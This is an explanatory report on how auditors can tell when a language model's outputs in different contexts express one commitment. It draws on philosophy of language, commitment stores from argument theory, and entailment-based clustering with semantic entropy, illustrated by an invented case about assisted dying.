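# Identifying an AI system's stated commitments as the same across contexts

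## What it means to identify a commitment and find it again

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The models behind chat assistants answer the same questions for millions of people, in many languages, and often under instructions from a business to speak as a tutor, a sales agent or a character in a story. Researchers, journalists and regulators want to report on the positions these models take, for example that a model leans towards one political party, or that it told a patient one thing and a doctor another. To do so, they have to treat several pieces of text, which the model produced at different times and in different words, as expressions of one commitment. They need to justify that step, and many of the tools for doing so come from the philosophy of language and the theory of argument, where scholars worked on the same problem for human speakers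 long before chatbots existed.

### Tokens, types and contents

Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* starts with a note to his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" and asks how many words it contains. The answer is two if we count kinds of word and four if we count inscriptions. The philosopher C. S. Peirce used "token" for a single dated occurrence and "type" for the kind that many occurrences share. In his example, a page may hold twenty tokens of "the", though English has only one word "the".

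An output, meaning one piece of text that a model produced on one occasion, is a token. A commitment that appears in many outputs is a type. So the sentence "the model expressed five opinions on immigration" is ambiguous in the same way as the homework note, and an auditor (anyone who examines a system's outputs in order to report on it) has to decide whether she is counting tokens or types. Software engineers also use "token" for the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but this report calls those "word pieces".

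To count types, we need a standard for when two tokens belong to the same type. Liebesman points out that publishers have printed *War and Peace* thousands of times, which is true of the novel but not of any single copy. If a library owns a Russian copy and an English one, whether it owns one work or two is a question of individuation, of what makes something one thing of its kind rather than two. If a librarian finds a copy with no title page and works out from the characters that it is Tolstoy's novel, she has reidentified the novel, meaning that she has recognised, in a new place, something she had met before. She could have a clear standard and still fail to recognise the book. With commitments, the more common problem is that people try to reidentify them before anyone has settled when two of them count as the same.

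Whether two statements express the same commitment depends on their content, not their wording. The content, which philosophers also call the proposition, is what a statement asserts. "Assisted dying should be legal" and "the law ought to let doctors help dying patients end their lives" may well have the same content, whereas the content of "I agree" changes with what the speaker is agreeing to.

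### Commitment and belief

A commitment is a content to which others can hold a speaker because of what the speaker has said. Saying a sentence does not always create a commitment, since a person can quote it, suppose it for the sake of argument or speak it on a stage. A speaker can also be committed to something without believing it. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of a guilty defendant who maintains his innocence in court and is therefore committed to a claim he knows is false. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, favors the view that commitment is an inference others draw from what somebody says and does, rather than a state of mind.

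Belief is harder to define. Schwitzgebel argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe something is to be disposed to do and to experience certain things. Someone who attributes a belief to a language model can use only the part of this account about doing. The belief is then a state that an observer attributes to the system to explain and predict its outputs and actions, with no implication that the system is conscious.

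Even for people, the line between commitment and belief is unclear. Walton and Johnson (2011), in *Editors’ Introduction*, report that attempts to draw a precise and widely accepted one have failed, apparently because nobody agrees on how to define belief. Still, the two require different evidence. A transcript can show a human speaker's commitment, but no single transcript can establish a belief, because a belief is a disposition that also covers occasions outside the transcript. Where the difference does not matter, "position" can cover both.

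### The commitment store

Argument theorists track commitments with commitment stores, which record each speaker's commitments turn by turn. The device comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) proposed to explain fallacies as breaches of the rules of a regulated dialogue. According to a reading guide from McMaster University, some of those rules fix what a speaker may say at a given point, and others govern the commitment stores.

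A commitment store is a running public list of what a speaker has asserted and not withdrawn. Prakken sets out the basic rules that recur throughout the later literature. Write *C* for the speaker's store and *p* for a content:

- A claim that *p* adds *p* to the store, so that *C* becomes *C* ∪ {*p*}.
- A concession, in which the speaker admits something that the other side has put forward, adds that item too: *C* ∪ {*p*}.
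- A retraction removes the item: *C* − {*p*}.

A request for reasons does not by itself change anyone's commitments. In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is safe and offers its airbag as the reason. Olga concedes that the car has an airbag but claims that it is not safe, since newspapers have reported airbags that expand without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers printed this but calls them unreliable. Olga then points to the car's very high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim. His commitment store still holds the airbag, the newspaper reports and the unreliability of newspapers, but no longer "my car is safe". Under the rules, it does not hold "my car is not safe" either, because that would take a further concession. An auditor who treats every retraction as a commitment to the opposite claim will therefore record commitments that nobody made.

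The procedure is partly mechanical. Each change depends only on the latest move and the store just before it, so anyone with the transcript can work out the result without knowing what the participants are thinking. Programmers have built dialogue games of this family into software, as Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) did for consultations among medical experts in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*. But the retraction rule can delete *p* only if somebody already knows which item *p* is. In Prakken's formal systems the items are formulas, so the notation settles which is which, and a participant can even favour one formula while doubting a logically equivalent one. Ordinary speech has no such notation. If Paul had said "I was wrong about the car", it would be unclear which entries to delete, because the store does not supply a standard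 for what counts as the same commitment.

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe widened the notion of commitment in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and Krabbe summarises their additions in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999). A speaker who asserts something must defend it on request, whereas one who merely concedes a point lets the other side use it and doesn't have to defend it. Some commitments are overt. Others, which they call "dark-side" commitments, have to be inferred from a person's background or behaviour, and even that person may be unaware of them. Walton's example is a reporter who condemns politicians for accepting expense-paid trips and big speaking fees but has accepted the same benefits herself. Walton also noticed a flaw in Hamblin's game, which let a player answer every question with "no commitment", much as chatbots can when asked about politics. In one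 of Walton's own games, if a player gives this answer about a dark-side commitment, it is moved to his list of overt commitments.

According to the American philosopher Robert Brandom, speakers play a game of giving and asking for reasons, and each keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. A statement gets its standing from this mutual assessment, as Fenoglio (2026) explains in *Asymmetric Communication*. Olga's tally of Paul's commitments may differ from Paul's own, and there is no official list to settle which is correct.

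### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model has no built-in commitment store. Its core is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings were fixed in training. Given a text, the function assigns a probability to every word piece that could come next. A simple routine then draws one piece at random, favoring the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. This process repeats on the longer text until the answer is complete. If an early draw happens to be "Yes", the rest of the answer will tend to argue for yes, but a different draw could have led to a different answer. Operators can turn the randomness down so that the routine nearly always takes the likeliest piece. Answers to an identically worded question then vary much less, though a small change in wording may still reverse them.

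A model's context is everything it receives before it answers: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the question, the language and the format. Within one context, an auditor can measure an endorsement rate, the share of repeated samples that affirm a given content. If the rate is 70 per cent, the probability that exactly one of two independent runs affirms the content is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. An auditor who asks twice will therefore get a split result about two times in five, even though the model has not changed. People's answers also vary, but an auditor cannot ask the same person a question a thousand times and erase their memory after each answer.

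A conversation's transcript stays in the context while the conversation lasts, so earlier claims can influence later ones. A new conversation starts without them unless the operator has added some form of memory.

### Six outputs on assisted dying

The following case is invented. An auditor holds six outputs of one model on whether assisted dying should be legal.

- (A) A user of a chat assistant asks the question in English. The model answers that assisted dying should be legal for adults with a terminal illness, and gives reasons.
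- (B) On a multiple-choice form, beside the statement "Assisted dying should be legal", the model selects "agree".
- (C) Another user asks in German, and the model answers in favour.
- (D) A user has told the model to play a hospice chaplain. In that role it answers that assisted dying should remain illegal.
- (E) Later in the conversation that began with A, the user objects, and the model withdraws its answer.
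- (F) A legislator asks for advice on four bills about end-of-life care. The model ranks the bill that would legalise assisted dying last.

Whether these outputs express one position involves four separate questions, and an output can pass one and fail another. A tally of three in favour, two against and one withdrawn mixes these questions together.

One question is whether the outputs have the same content. A is limited to adults with a terminal illness, while B has no limit. The German answer may depend on the word *Sterbehilfe*, which people also use for the withdrawal of life support. F does not claim that assisted dying should be illegal. Perhaps the bill came last because it was poorly drafted, and someone who favours legalisation could then give exactly the same advice.

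The auditor must also ask whether each output is a real commitment. B is one word on a form that did not allow the answer "it depends". Hamblin wanted to "give the dialectical rules themselves a chance to determine what is a statement" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010), and on that approach the auditor would first have to say what the rules of form-filling are. If F reveals any commitment, it is something like a dark-side commitment, which she must infer from the ranking. Fenoglio would go further and deny that any of the six outputs commits the model to anything. In Fenoglio's view, to undertake a commitment is to take part in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and no amount of behaviour can show that a system does this. Fenoglio leaves open whether some future institution could give a machine a place in such a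 practice. Even if the auditor accepted this view, she would still have work to do, because the people who rely on the outputs would need to know which of them to treat as one claim.

To express the same commitment, the outputs must also have the same holder, meaning the entity the position belongs to. If the holder is the model, A and D contradict each other. If D instead belongs to the chaplain, a persona the model took on at the user's request, they don't conflict. A third possibility is that each conversation is a separate holder. A and C would then be two separate commitments that happen to agree.

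Finally, a position must still be in force. E is a retraction, so under the rule the item leaves the store. If each conversation has its own store, E cancels A and leaves B and C in force. If the model has a single store, one English speaker's objection has also cancelled the answer that a German user received and may still be relying on. Dates do not help much, because if the operator has not altered the model and it carries no memory between conversations, an output from Tuesday does not update one from Monday. Both are draws from the same source and could as easily have come in the other order.

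Because the questions interact, two careful auditors can describe the same six texts very differently. If the first treats the model as the holder and reads the contents loosely, she will find a view in favour, with two contradictions and a lapse. If the second treats each conversation as a holder, he will find five separate stores, because A and E share a store, and he will find that the answer is no longer in the shared store.

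### What presupposes an answer

An evaluator who says that the model is biased towards legalisation is assuming that A, B and C have the same content and the same holder, and needs a reason for setting D and F aside. A charge of dishonesty further requires that a single party told people incompatible things, or said things that differ from what it believes. It looks bad that a member of the public got A and a legislator got F, but that alone doesn't meet this requirement. Walton makes a similar point about the reporter and her free trips. The accusation of hypocrisy depends on a conflict between her commitments, and formal models alone cannot establish whether there is one, so somebody has to examine what she said in context.

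Promises show the dependence most clearly. In Krabbe's example, a man assures his partner that he will be home at six for dinner guests, then phones to say that it will probably be ten. Everyone knows who promised, what he promised and when he took it back. An assistant might tell a customer on Monday that it will not pass on her medical details, and an output in another conversation on Thursday might pass them on. She would have a grievance against the company that runs the assistant either way, but to find that the model broke a promise, an auditor would have to show that Monday's statement covered what happened on Thursday, that it bound somebody, that the same holder acted on both days, and that nothing in between had released that holder from the promise.

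## When two statements have the same content

An auditor can't tell whether a chatbot's output on Thursday broke a promise it made on Monday without first knowing whether the two concern the same thing, which requires a standard for sameness of content. *Propositions and Same-Saying* (2011), the introduction to a volume of workshop papers, lists the many standards philosophers have proposed, from the finest to the coarsest. The finest never gives two different sentences the same content, while the coarsest gives all true sentences one content and all false sentences another, so "snow is white" has the same content as "Paris is in France". People do use the finest standard to audit chatbots, though nobody would use the coarsest.

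### Same sentence, same situations

Checking whether two statements use the same sentence is an unreliable way to tell whether they have the same content, although a simple program can do it without anyone interpreting the statements. The same sentence can differ in content from one speaker to another. If Anna and Bill each say "I am terrified of snakes", one has spoken about Anna and the other about Bill. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, points out that the sounds "Empedokles liebt" make a German sentence meaning that Empedocles loves, but can also pass for the English "Empedocles leaped". Different sentences can also have the same content. A language model seldom words a long answer the same way twice, so an auditor who relied on matching sentences would count almost as many commitments as outputs.

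The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines the content of a statement as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two statements have the same content when those sets are identical, even if their wording differs. "The bottle is half full" and "the bottle is half empty" therefore have the same content. The account also defines entailment and incompatibility, which an auditor needs. If |*p*| is the set of situations in which *p* is true, then *p* entails *q* when |*p*| ⊆ |*q*|, and the two are incompatible when |*p*| ∩ |*q*| = ∅.

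Stalnaker explained why he ignored wording in a passage of *Inquiry* (1984) that Stanley quotes at length in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. He thought that to believe *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if *p* were true. On this view, the possibilities you distinguish are what matter for action, and two people can distinguish the same possibilities while representing them in very different forms.

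Stalnaker's account has trouble with statements that are true in every situation or in none. A tutoring program that tells one pupil that 7 × 8 = 54 and another that 7 × 8 = 63 has made two different mistakes. But neither equation is true in any possible situation, so on his account they have the same content, the empty set.

Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker’s theory of belief ascriptions*, derives a stranger result from the view that statements true in the same situations have the same content. If *q* follows necessarily from *p*, then "*p*" and "*p* and *q*" are true in the same situations, so anyone who believes *p* also believes *p* and *q*, and therefore believes *q*. Since a mathematical truth follows necessarily from everything, anyone who believes anything believes Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove.

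Stalnaker (1976), in *Possible Worlds*, admits that his criterion has "notoriously problematic consequences" but holds that he can explain them away. When we say somebody doesn't believe the theorem, he argues, we may mean only that she doesn't believe a certain sentence is true. Speaks objects that she may know what the sentence means. Since the theorem is a necessary truth, her knowledge of the meaning entails that the sentence is true, so by the same derivation she also believes the sentence is true.

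### What a rational person could accept

The German logician Gottlob Frege drew finer distinctions between contents. Under Frege's test, two statements differ in content if a rational person who understands both could accept one and reject the other. For example, "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are two names for one drug. A patient who has seen the names on different packets, but doesn't know they refer to the same drug, could believe that paracetamol is safe to take with ibuprofen and deny that acetaminophen is. The two statements are true in the same situations, but they differ in content under Frege's test. This difference helps explain why she will take tablets from one packet and not from the other.

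The test may be too sensitive, since it seems to separate even perfect synonyms. Davidson discusses an example from a debate started by the logician Benson Mates. Nobody doubts that whoever believes a consul's term lasted less than a fortnight believes it lasted less than a fortnight. If we change the last word to "period of fourteen days", somebody may well doubt it, perhaps because she is thinking of a child who isn't sure how long a fortnight is. By Frege's test, then, the two sentences differ in content. If we can do this with any pair of synonyms, testing sentences this way is hardly more useful than comparing them word for word.

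Alonzo Church and Wilfrid Sellars replied that we should separate what words mean when the speaker uses them from how the people she is describing use them. Davidson doubts that anyone can make this separation cleanly. Suppose a man says that there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point we stop attributing bizarre beliefs about hippopotamuses to him and conclude that by "hippopotamus" he means an orange. Before that point, Davidson argues, there may be no fact about whether he has odd beliefs or we have translated him wrongly.

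### Samesaying and inference

Davidson's own proposal starts from how people report what others say. He splits "Galileo said that the earth moves" into two utterances, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves." The word "that" points to the reporter's next utterance, and the report is true if something Galileo uttered matches it in content. Galileo and the reporter are then "samesayers". Biro (2021) stresses in *What Galileo Said* that samesaying relates utterances rather than sentences, so the sentences need not be synonymous. This fits an auditor's work quite well. Her evidence is dated outputs, she writes her report in her own words, and she can report an Italian output in English without first finding a sentence that means the same thing whoever utters it.

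Davidson's account doesn't settle doubtful cases. He deliberately leaves unanalysed what makes two utterances match, because he wants to explain the logical form of reports and takes for granted that speakers can already recognise a match. He also accepts that if there is one correct way to report what somebody said, there are others that use sentences with clearly different meanings. Two auditors could therefore report the same output differently without either being wrong.

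In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom locates the meaning of a statement in its inferential role, which is what counts as a reason for it, what follows from it and what it rules out. Two statements have the same content when their inferential roles match. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, recommend this approach for language models, partly because it doesn't require deciding whether a model has intentions or a mind. An auditor can apply it by asking follow-up questions and comparing what the model is prepared to conclude in each context.

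The conclusions people draw from a statement depend on their other beliefs, which makes it difficult to define content by inference. Suppose two doctors both say that assisted dying should be legal for the terminally ill. One thinks doctors often misjudge how long a patient has left, and infers that some people with years to live will qualify. The other trusts the prognoses and does not infer this. If every inference counts towards content, the doctors have said different things, and people who disagree about anything relevant can hardly ever mean the same thing by a sentence. If only some inferences count, someone has to say which ones, and the hippopotamus example suggests that this is hard. Brandom can answer that the relevant inferences are those speakers ought to draw, but speakers also disagree about which ones those are.

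### Words that shift with speaker, time and place

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he could say "I am making a mess". In another example, a professor knows that his meeting starts at noon but sits motionless in his office at noon until he realises that the meeting starts now.

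When comparing outputs, an auditor can replace words like "here" and "today" with names and dates, and often has to. Frege observed that someone who said something yesterday using "today" must use "yesterday" to say the same thing now. "Assisted dying is legal" is true of the Netherlands and false of Poland, so a model that affirms the sentence to a Dutch user and denies it to a Polish one has not contradicted itself. "Assisted dying should be legal" also leaves the country unstated. If output A concerns the law in England and output C concerns the law in Germany, someone could accept one and reject the other because the two countries have different safeguards.

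Perry's examples show what the replacement leaves out. Every shopper who is ready to say "I am making a mess" will look in his own cart, though each believes something about a different person. Perry says that these shoppers share a belief state but do not believe the same thing. Conversely, the professor believes the same thing about noon all morning, but believes it in a new way when noon arrives. Decades later, in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still defended the claim that some words of this kind are essential. A similar distinction applies to models. Suppose an operator's rule is that the assistant on the Hill Street pharmacy's website must not discuss doses. A model could state this rule correctly and still discuss doses if nothing in its context indicates that it is running on that website. An auditor needs to record the form in which the model accepts the rule in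 order to predict what it will do, but not to check whether it has the rule right.

### Pierre in two languages

Saul Kripke's essay *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) describes Pierre, a Frenchman who at first speaks only French. He hears about a beautiful city called Londres and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an unattractive part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating. He comes to say "London is not pretty" and will not say "London is pretty". He never realises that London is Londres, and he still thinks Londres is pretty.

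Sider's *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* sets out the few principles that the puzzle needs. If a normal speaker sincerely and on reflection assents to a sentence, he believes what it expresses (the disquotational principle). A stronger version adds that a speaker who isn't holding back will assent to whatever he believes. The last principle is that if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another is also true. We can then conclude that Pierre believes that London is pretty, because of what he assents to in French, and that he does not believe this, because he refuses to assent to it in English. Kripke thought that every description of Pierre leads us to say something "either plainly false or downright contradictory" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Twin Cities*, 2010).

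Philosophers disagree about which step to give up. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre. Graeme Forbes argued in a 1994 paper, whose abstract The Logic Museum reprints, that the puzzle concerns only how hard it is for other people to report a confused person's beliefs. Laurier regards Kripke's examples as variants of older puzzles, including the one about the fortnight. By Frege's test, Pierre's two sentences differ in more than the "not", because "Londres" and "London" contribute different contents. Pierre then doesn't contradict himself, but "London is pretty" no longer has exactly the same content as "Londres est jolie". An auditor who accepted this view could never be sure that her English report of a German output had the same content as the original.

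A model that favours assisted dying in German and opposes it in English resembles Pierre in Kripke's puzzle about belief, but only part of the puzzle applies to it. The translation principle applies because it concerns sentences. The disquotational principle requires a sincere, reflective speaker, and whether a model's "yes" qualifies is a separate question. The stronger version of that principle requires a firm disposition to assent or not, but a model might endorse the claim in 80 of 100 German samples and 30 of 100 English ones.

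Pierre's beliefs about London conflict because he doesn't know that it is the city he calls Londres, but most chatbots, if asked, will say that the two are the same. When a chatbot's answers differ between German and English, the cause may be that the texts it learned from take different sides in the two languages, or that the question changed in translation. The auditor should check the translation first, because if *Sterbehilfe* in the German question covered turning off a ventilator and the English wording did not, the answers may not conflict.

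The puzzle about Pierre loses much of its force if it concerns commitments rather than beliefs. It is hard to see how a logical man could believe both that London is pretty and that it isn't. But a commitment store can hold a claim and its negation, and a bilingual listener could hold Pierre to both. When she tells him that Londres is London, he will have to withdraw one of them. Until then, his commitments conflict even though he has made no error in reasoning.

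### A principle and a verdict

Suppose a model tells one user that adults with a terminal illness should be able to choose an assisted death, and tells another that Margaret, who is seventy and dying of cancer, should be able to choose one. These are different commitments, even though the second follows from the first together with the facts about Margaret.

On Stalnaker's criterion, the principle and the verdict about Margaret have different contents, since there are situations in which Margaret may choose and other dying people may not. But "*p*" and "*p* and *q*" have the same content when *q* follows from *p*, as Speaks points out, so if we hold the facts about Margaret fixed, adding the verdict to the principle adds no content. It therefore matters which output an auditor finds first. She can use the principle to hold the model to the verdict, but she can't use the verdict alone to hold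 it to the principle, because other principles would support the same verdict, such as one about unbearable pain or one that leaves every case to a judge.

In everyday reporting, we distinguish what someone said from what follows from it. A journalist who has seen only the principle could reasonably write that the model's position implies Margaret should be able to choose an assisted death, but would be wrong to write that the model said so. Under Prakken's rules, too, only the principle would enter the store, unless the auditor decides to add its consequences. If she adds them and the model then won't accept the verdict about Margaret, she will find an inconsistency. Otherwise, she may find only that the principle had an exception the model hadn't mentioned, such as one for patients with untreated depression.

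### Counting A, B and C

In the earlier example, A supports assisted dying for terminally ill adults, B agrees with the unrestricted statement "Assisted dying should be legal", and C is a German answer in favour. To apply the criteria, we will assume that B means any adult should be able to choose an assisted death, and that C is a single unrestricted German sentence in which *Sterbehilfe* means only assisted dying.

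Many philosophers think that basic moral truths, like mathematical ones, are true in every possible situation. If they are right, all these truths have the same content by Stalnaker's criterion. We can adjust the criterion to avoid this by using the laws a country might have as the possible situations and asking which of them would satisfy each statement.

| Criterion | Number of contents | Reason |
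|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 3 | The wording differs each time. |
| Same possible situations | 2 | A law that covered only terminally ill adults would satisfy A, but not B or C. |
| Frege's test | 3 | A also differs from B in scope, and someone who learned *Sterbehilfe* from talk about ventilators could accept B and reject C. |
| Samesaying | 1 or 2 | "The model said that assisted dying should be legal" is a fair newspaper report of all three, but a health lawyer would report A separately. |
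| Same inferential role | 2 or 3 | B and C support a right for people with chronic but non-fatal illnesses, and A does not. C may have further implications for German readers. |

The counts also depend on the details we filled in. If *Sterbehilfe* in C includes turning off life support, a law could satisfy B but not C by allowing assisted dying while forbidding doctors to turn off a ventilator. There would then be three contents under Stalnaker's criterion. So readers learn very little from the statement "the model expressed two positions on assisted dying" unless they also know which criterion was used and how each output was interpreted.

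### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

Perhaps none of these criteria is right for every purpose. *Propositions and Same-Saying* reports David Lewis's suspicion that the word "proposition" stands for "a jumble of conflicting desiderata". Philosophers want propositions to be what people believe and assert, what is true or false, and what sentences contribute to longer sentences, and perhaps nothing can do all of this. One response is to use a fine criterion for belief and a coarse one for what people say. Similarly, an auditor could choose a criterion to suit her purpose.

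Two people can correctly classify the same outputs differently when they have different purposes. Suppose an assistant tells some users that paracetamol is safe to take with ibuprofen and tells others that acetaminophen, the same drug under another name, is not. A safety inspector should treat these as conflicting claims about one drug, because one group of patients has received bad advice whichever name they used. An engineer who wants to predict what the next user will read should keep them apart, because the answer depends on the name the user types.

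Knowing the purpose of a comparison does not always determine the criterion for sameness of content. Stalnaker and Perry both wanted to explain action, but Stalnaker concluded that only the possibilities in which a belief is true matter, while Perry concluded that how a person believes something matters as well. Restating the purpose will not settle their disagreement, which is about what explains behaviour. For a model, an auditor can at least test the point by checking whether its answers change when she replaces one name with another name for the same thing.

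A more worrying objection is that if the auditor may choose the criterion, whether a model is inconsistent seems to depend on her choice. A developer who wanted a clean report could ask for Frege's test, under which the two answers about the drug have different contents and do not contradict each other. A hostile critic could use a criterion so coarse that A and B both count as "in favour of assisted dying", and then accuse the model of contradicting A when it tells a healthy user that he should not qualify.

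The auditor can publish her criterion for whether two outputs match before she collects any, much as medical researchers register the outcome they will measure before a trial begins. This prevents her from trying several criteria and reporting the one that gives the result she wanted, though she will still have to judge borderline cases. The criterion may still be a poor one, and a developer could publish a very forgiving one beforehand. But readers could then object to it, and if the outputs are also published, they can apply a stricter one.

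The choice of criterion also matters less in some cases. Suppose a model tells one user that paracetamol is safe to take with ibuprofen and tells another that it is not, in the same language and using the same words in the same sense. The two statements contradict each other under every criterion described here.

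## How software decides that two outputs say the same thing

An auditor can apply her published criterion to six outputs by hand, but ten thousand outputs form almost fifty million pairs, so she needs software to compare them. The software usually relies on a judge, which decides whether two texts match. The judge is either a language model or a smaller model trained to compare sentences. Judges make mistakes, and grouping outputs by their verdicts can make those mistakes worse.

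Software can compare outputs in some formats without a judge. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) counts two multiple-choice answers as equivalent if they select the same option, and two mathematical answers as equivalent if the results are equal, whatever reasoning led to them. A rule like this makes no errors in comparing final answers, but it ignores the reasons for them. If two outputs select "agree" on assisted dying, it counts them as equivalent even if one supports it out of concern for suffering and the other to save hospitals money.

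### Entailment in both directions

The standard method for comparing free text grew out of research on chatbots that make things up. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed measuring a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and seeing how much the meaning of its answers varies. They grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and measured the spread over the groups, which they called semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that this measure tracks how often models make up answers.

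McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Sample *n* outputs to the same question.
2. Take pairs of outputs and ask the judge whether the second follows from the first, and then whether the first follows from the second. Each time the judge returns "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". In the strict version, two outputs belong in one cluster only if both verdicts are "entailment".
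3. Compute the entropy over the clusters. If *p*ᵢ is the share of outputs in cluster *i*, then SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

The entropy is 0 when all the outputs fall into one cluster and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when each output has its own cluster. The original version also weights each output by the probability the model assigned it. Commercial providers often withhold those probabilities, but McCabe and colleagues found that using each cluster's unweighted share of the outputs gives almost the same distribution. An auditor can use these shares directly, because the share of outputs in the cluster that affirms a content is the endorsement rate for that content.

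The judge has to check both directions because entailment often runs only one way. Checking only one direction could merge support for assisted dying for any adult with support for it only for the terminally ill. With a perfect judge, the two-way check would group statements that are true in the same situations, which is Stalnaker's criterion. Actual judges apply a looser standard. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, prompted a model to decide whether one possible answer "semantically entails" another, without defining the term.

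The judge's prompt also includes the question, which can matter a great deal for short answers. "Only the dying" is hard to interpret without knowing that the question was who should qualify. Some versions leave the question out to save computing time.

### Ten outputs in one cluster or two

Suppose we ask a model ten times who should qualify for assisted dying. It answers "people who are terminally ill" (X) four times, "people who are dying" (Y) three times and "people near the end of life" (Z) three times. The judge matches X with Y and Y with Z, but not X with Z, perhaps because a healthy 98-year-old is near the end of life without being terminally ill.

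One common kind of program compares each output with the first member of every existing cluster. If the first output is an X, the Ys join its cluster, but the Zs do not match X and form another. The clusters have seven and three members, so the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A second kind of program links every matched pair and groups all outputs connected by a chain of links. The Ys connect the Xs to the Zs, so all ten outputs land in one cluster and the entropy is 0.

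| Procedure | Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with first member, starting from X | 7 and 3 | 0.61 |
| Compare with first member, starting from Y | 10 | 0 |
| Compare with first member, starting from Z | 6 and 4 | 0.67 |
| Link all matched pairs | 10 | 0 |

The judge returned the same verdicts in all four rows. Under the first procedure, the number of positions the auditor reports can depend on which output the program reads first. The second procedure avoids this, but a report of perfect agreement would hide that the judge did not match twelve of the forty-five pairs.

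*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares each answer with the most probable member of each cluster, which needs a few dozen short queries per prompt instead of one for every pair. The paper acknowledges that this assumes sameness is transitive, meaning that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026), an audit of models that answer questions about images, links all the pairs that entail each other.

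Mutual entailment is transitive, so the choice of program wouldn't matter if the judge never erred. But random errors can make the judge's verdicts intransitive. Suppose three outputs have the same content, and the judge recognises each pair as a match with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it misses exactly one pair, which makes the verdicts intransitive, is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 24 per cent. Verdicts can also be intransitive without any randomness if the judge accepts pairs that are only close in meaning. It might match "terminally ill" with "dying", and "dying" with "near the end of life", but not "terminally ill" with "near the end of life".

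False matches do more damage when software links every pair judged to match. Suppose ten outputs express two positions, five outputs each, and the judge wrongly matches 2 per cent of the pairs that differ. There are twenty-five such pairs, so if the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 per cent. One false match is enough to merge the two positions if the judge has connected the outputs within each. Comparing each output only with the first member of each cluster takes fewer verdicts, which leaves fewer chances for a wrong merge, but one missed match can start a cluster that should not exist. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how wrong splits inflate the apparent disagreement and wrong merges conceal real disagreement.

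An auditor could report both a strict grouping and a loose one. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* takes a similar approach. Several variants of one model judge each pair of outputs, and the program uses the lower end of their estimates to form fine clusters and the upper end to link those clusters into coarser ones. A conclusion about a model that holds under both groupings does not depend on the borderline verdicts.

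### How often judges agree with people

McCabe and colleagues tested software that groups responses by meaning, using 131 questions with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". They collected 100 responses to each question from the model GPT-4o-mini, and a person sorted the responses by meaning. They measured the share of response pairs on which the software and the person agreed whether the two belonged together. On questions where the person found more than one meaning, a language model used as a judge scored 0.84, and a much smaller model trained to recognise entailment scored 0.85. A third method, which represents each response as a list of numbers and groups responses whose numbers are close, scored between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the settings.

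The results are easier to interpret for questions where the person had found only one meaning, because every pair of answers should match. The small model scored 0.89 and the language model 0.80, which means the language model separated a fifth of the pairs that belonged together. Moving eleven of a hundred answers with the same meaning into a second cluster would have about this effect, and would produce an entropy of about 0.35 nats where the right value is 0. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure, since the language model did better than the small one on an index of shared information between the two sortings. These were also short answers that one person had sorted, and an essay about assisted dying contains more to disagree about.

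Other figures look better, mostly because the tasks are easier. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites audits that found about 94 per cent accuracy on short factual questions, with most errors on wordy refusals. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) had five annotators check 1,072 pairs of reworded questions, and they agreed with the software on 96.9 to 98.0 per cent of them. But the check covered only rewordings the software had kept, so it doesn't show how many good ones the software had rejected. The judge's size seems to matter less than one might expect. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared a small judge with a far larger one from the same family and found that their accuracy differed by an average of 1.4 per cent. The small judge was usually stricter and rejected correct answers with unusual wording.

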